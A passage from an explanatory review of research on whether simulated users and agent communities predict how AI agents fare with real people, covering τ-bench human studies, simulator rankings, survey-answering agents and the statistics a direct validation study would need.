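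Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might learn more general habits, even if it only ever cooked with itself. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, later research supported this idea. They trained an agent in many kitchens with many partners, then had 73 people play with it and with five other kinds of agent, in random order. The new agent earned the most with people, and it had also done best with unfamiliar AI partners and with imitation humans. It did so in kitchens it had not trained in, although four of the other five agents had trained in them.

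The agent that did best in simulation therefore also did best with people. With six agents, this would happen by chance one time in six. Zhang and colleagues' AI partners were also separately trained agents, not exact copies, so their test is more like the Concordia Contest than like GovSim.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Many newer tests use a language model to play the person an agent is supposed to serve. In τ-bench, a widely used example, an agent works for an online shop or an airline and a *user simulator* plays the customer. The simulator receives written instructions, such as to return one item and change the address on another order. At the end, a program checks whether the shop's database is in the right state. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers with people and left the agent unchanged.

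In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent always failed to tasks it always completed. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, averaged over the six levels. The average with simulated customers is 50% by design, since the levels run from 0% to 100% in equal steps. These averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Tasks that always failed with simulated customers succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation did so only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Regardless of direction, the gap between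 simulated and real success rates averaged 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent that can solve a task 30% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of failing it five times in a row, so the true success rate on some tasks labelled 0% was probably higher. This does not explain why the agent did so badly with people on the 60% tasks, although there were only three such tasks.

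The size of the error also depended on who the customer was. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

| Participants | Average gap from simulation (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
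| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

Chance could explain the differences between countries. The difference between the two American dialects is less likely to be due to chance, and it grows with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap could not have appeared in a simulated community whose inhabitants all write like one language model.

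*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 as an agent on all 165 shop and airline tasks, with 451 American participants and 31 simulated customers, each based on a different model. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

Differences in the conversations may explain this. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote a short message 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only write that they needed help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers were more likely to try another approach politely than to complain. More capable models were not reliably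 better at playing customers. In a small experiment, Zhou, Sun and colleagues described these differences to a simulator and asked it to behave more like a person. Some of its habits became more humanlike, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

The same habits could make agents look better in a simulated community. In GovSim or the Nepalese town, every neighbour is a language model that may be unusually patient and forthcoming. An agent that never learns to deal with a curt, vague or angry neighbour would do no worse there.

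### Does the ranking of models hold?

If simulated people made every agent look 14 points better, a buyer could still use the results to choose between agents. To find out whether agents rank in the same order with simulated people as with real ones, researchers have to compare several agents with both. Seshadri and colleagues used a single agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second agent, but only to check the ranking of the simulators.

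*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine assistants, all based on models from 2024. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with the assistants on maths problems or on a document such as an email or a blog post. The participants rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user with the same assistants, and a model judge rated these simulated conversations.

With simple instructions, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. The simulated students wrote nearly 90 words per message, while people averaged about 16. Dou and colleagues then gave the simulator a profile of each real user, covering traits such as message length and how readily the person asked for clarification. The profiles raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

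These figures are encouraging, but they do not show how well a simulation predicts the ranking of the nine models. Dou and colleagues calculated them from 27 groups, one for each model at each of three levels of difficulty or with each of three kinds of document. A simulator can therefore score well by predicting lower ratings for hard problems, whichever model is the tutor. In the document task, people gave all the assistants similar ratings except for two small models, so much of the agreement could come from separating those two from the rest.

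Another difficulty is that Dou and colleagues drew the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to reproduce. A student who keeps objecting may be a critical person or may have had a bad tutor. If the profile records the objections as a personality trait, some information about the tutor's quality leaks into the prediction. A true forecast would use profiles written before the person used the assistant.

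*EIBench* (2026) comes closer to testing social skill, because it measures how well models help people manage their emotions. People talked to two unnamed models about the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with another's. The two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93, so they agreed with each other more than either agreed with people. People's choices depended more than the simulators' rankings did on how a model positioned itself in the conversation, such as Gemini's habit of suggesting that "we" solve a problem together. Using a second simulator from another company therefore would not have exposed the bias that both shared.

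High correlations can also come from including some very weak agents. *GAUGE* (2026) used a model judge to rank 25 customer-service agents and found a correlation of 0.94 with results that a program could check. But the judge's ranking failed on 31% of pairs of strong, nearly equal agents, and on less than 1% of pairs that were far apart. People choosing between the latest models are usually comparing strong, nearly equal agents.

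The most human-like simulator may not give the most accurate ranking of agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as games and web apps. The simulator from SimulatorArena best recovered the ranking of agents from real users' reactions, but a different one came closest to people's behaviour, both on average and in individual sessions. The same model judge labelled the reactions of the real and simulated users, so any bias towards a certain agent could have made the two rankings look more alike.

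Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also checked whether existing quality tests for simulators can detect faults introduced on purpose. They introduced ten, such as changing the user's goal or telling the user to accept broken work. Three existing sets of measures each caught five or six. None caught a simulated user that had instructions to favour one agent, although this fault directly distorts a ranking. Cutting conversations short made the simulator look better, because simulated users normally talked for longer than people did and the change brought their average closer to the human one. Yet some of these users left before checking the work. The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but they had designed those measures with such faults in mind.

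### Agents that answer surveys

Most of the large studies of whether agents behave like people have used surveys. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, who led the Smallville project, worked with others to build agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. Each agent then predicted how its interviewee would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

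The best-known result is an accuracy of 85%, but this does not mean that the agents gave the right answer 85% of the time. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the study divides each agent's accuracy by the person's consistency when they took the survey again two weeks later:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's own consistency

Agents based on GPT-4o matched 60% of people's answers to a question about environmental spending. Normalising by how often people repeated their own answers raised the figure to 74%, which implies that they did so about 81% of the time. Accuracy varied a good deal between questions. On spending for space exploration, the agents matched only 33% of answers, about the same as random guessing among the three main options.

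*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individuals, reports that agents given only demographic information reached about 70%. The interview added about 15 points to what a model could infer from facts such as age and sex. The interview agents also predicted personality scores and choices in economic games about as well. However, the paper notes that comparing answers is a narrow test of likeness, because it does not involve talking to the agent or following it over time.

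AI predictions need to be compared with simple baselines, which can be surprisingly accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the distance between predicted and real answers. If 60% of a group say yes to a question and a model predicts 55%, the distance is 0.05. On questions withheld from its training, a specialised AI model had an average distance of 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for the national figure. The AI model was therefore only about one percentage point more accurate than the national figure. On a separate set of new questions, the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.037 and 0.033, better than the specialised model's 0.047.

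*SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets of human behaviour to allow comparisons across many kinds of question. It includes only datasets with many participants and self-contained questions with multiple-choice or ranked answers. This makes the scoring consistent but rules out anything that depends on a previous exchange. A model could match the share of people who say that promises matter even if it doesn't keep its own promises.

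### From individual answers to whole communities

Even agents that individually resemble people might not form a human-like community. Agents respond to each other, so if each is slightly too patient, the result can be a town where nobody ever raises a price or ends a friendship. Comparisons with human groups are therefore more informative than comparisons with individuals. For example, talking helps both GovSim's agents and the people in Ostrom's experiments, but agents in the Nepalese town spent much less of a cash grant than French households did.

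Few studies make such comparisons. Ryu and colleagues cite works, including a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg, arguing that the main obstacle for such simulations is validation, not believability. Smallville illustrates the problem because in its main evaluation people judged how believable the agents' answers were. An observer may find it believable that five guests come to a party, but would probably have found two or nine just as believable.

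One way to respond to this criticism is to narrow the claim, as Ryu and colleagues do. They ask whether an agent meets specific requirements a game designer has written down, not whether it is believable in general. This works for a game character, but it does not help an economist who wants to know how a tax would affect a real town.

*MiniCorp* checks its simulated market against research on real ones. It looks at whether a decision such as a price cut moves sales in the right direction and over a realistic time, who gains and loses from it, and what the company has to give up. It does not expect the numbers to match, because prices and sales vary between products and periods. It also tests the whole market together, since parts that are realistic on their own can produce strange results when combined. The paper warns of *simulator overfitting*, in which agents learn quirks of the simulation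 that do not exist in real markets. However, these checks cover the environment, and a realistic market does not make the agents in it behave like people.

Longer simulations are even harder to validate. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) reports that Agentopia, a 2026 project, ran 100 agents for ten simulated years. The agents keep weekly diaries, plan whom to contact and revise their personal profiles every year. *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026) explains that Agentopia also gives agents "life rewards" and uses the records of their lives to improve models' role-playing. A model trained this way might become better at playing a character, but that would not show that it had learned to get along with people. All the social feedback came from other models, a limitation that Agentopia's creators acknowledge.

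In Luo's smaller version, five agents on a small model shared an apartment for about a year in each of three runs. No agent died, and all ended with physical health of at least 93 out of 100. Between 14% and 18% of the agents' records of solitary activities repeated an earlier record word for word. Li found similar repetition when eight models each generated five events a day for 40 days. Within any five-day window, more than 95% of the events on average belonged to a category that had already appeared.

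People also work, eat and sleep in much the same way every day, so repetition alone does not make these lives unrealistic. Li gives no figure for real people, which makes it hard to judge how much repetition would be too much. Diaries kept by real people, sorted into the same categories, would allow a comparison. Li's company also sells a system meant to reduce repetition.

Researchers faced a related problem with online games. In a 2010 paper on what he called the mapping principle, the communication scholar Dmitri Williams argued that people do not necessarily act in a virtual world as they do offline, and that researchers have to establish where the two correspond. A player might rob a stranger in a game because nobody really gets hurt, but bargain as hard there as at a street market.

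Two gaps separate a simulated community from ordinary life. An agent may act differently from a person in the same game, and that person may act differently at home. Carroll and colleagues' experiment covers only the first gap, because the people in it were playing a video game. The participants in the τ-bench studies were role-playing and had no money at stake if a return went wrong. Project Deal avoided this problem because its participants had to accept whatever their agents bought.

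### What a direct test would need

To find out whether a score from a simulated community predicts success among people, researchers would have to test many models in the community, then let the same models deal with people and compare the two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

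With eight models, the correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, no more than one time in 20. If the best model in simulation came fifth with people and the four below it each moved up a place, the squared differences in rank would add up to 16 + 4 = 20 and the correlation would be 0.76. If it came sixth and the five below it each moved up, the sum would be 25 + 5 = 30 and the correlation would be 0.64, so one model's result could determine whether the study finds a significant correlation.

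Eight models would also be too few to detect a moderately strong link reliably. If the true correlation were 0.7, a study of that size would miss it more than half the time. To detect it four times out of five, a study would need about 15 models, or about 30 if the true correlation were 0.5. GAUGE similarly estimates that the smallest correlation it could detect with 25 agents is 0.54.

Noise makes the task harder. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models and not luck, and it limits the correlation that a study can observe:

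observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in simulation × reliability with people)

If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.5. More simulation runs improve the first reliability, but improving the second requires each model to deal with many people. When one model runs one shop, as in Project Vend, researchers can't separate the model's ability from its luck in getting generous or mischievous customers.

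The study would also have to show that the community measures something beyond general ability. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a maths exam might predict success with people too. Suppose the community score has a correlation of 0.80 with success among people, but an exam has correlations of 0.85 with that success and 0.90 with the community score. The link that remains once the exam is taken into account is the partial correlation:

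(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.15

In this case, the elaborate simulated community would add almost nothing to the exam. Researchers should therefore report a cheap general benchmark alongside the community score, and include enough models of similar strength to see whether the community score distinguishes between them.

Whether a simulation's results carry over to people also depends on which human outcome it is meant to predict. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that when τ-bench's program marked a conversation as a failure, people considered it successful 70.6% of the time. When the program marked one as a success, people considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. A simulation could therefore predict the program's verdicts well and people's judgments badly, or the reverse.

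One possible study would give 15 models the same scaffold and have each sell second-hand goods to members of the public for several weeks. Researchers would first record the simulated scores and publish their predictions, then assign customers to models at random without telling them which model they had. The main outcomes would be the money earned, the share of promises kept and whether customers returned to the same agent. Repeat business would help distinguish an agent that treats people well from one that profits from each customer once.

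Short conversations with people are affordable. Dou and colleagues' tutoring sessions cost $5.33 each, so 100 sessions with each of 15 models would cost about $8,000. Several weeks of trade would cost much more, since the goods, deliveries and any losses would be real. Researchers could reduce the cost by doing as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend: comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people.

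No study of this kind appears to exist for tests that combine earning a living with dealing with others. The closest studies each lack something important. Zhang and colleagues compared how six agents performed with artificial and with human partners, but only at cooking in a video game. Dou and colleagues compared nine assistants, but on tasks without money, rivals or lasting relationships. Project Deal involved real goods and owners, but only two models, which bargained with each other and not with people.
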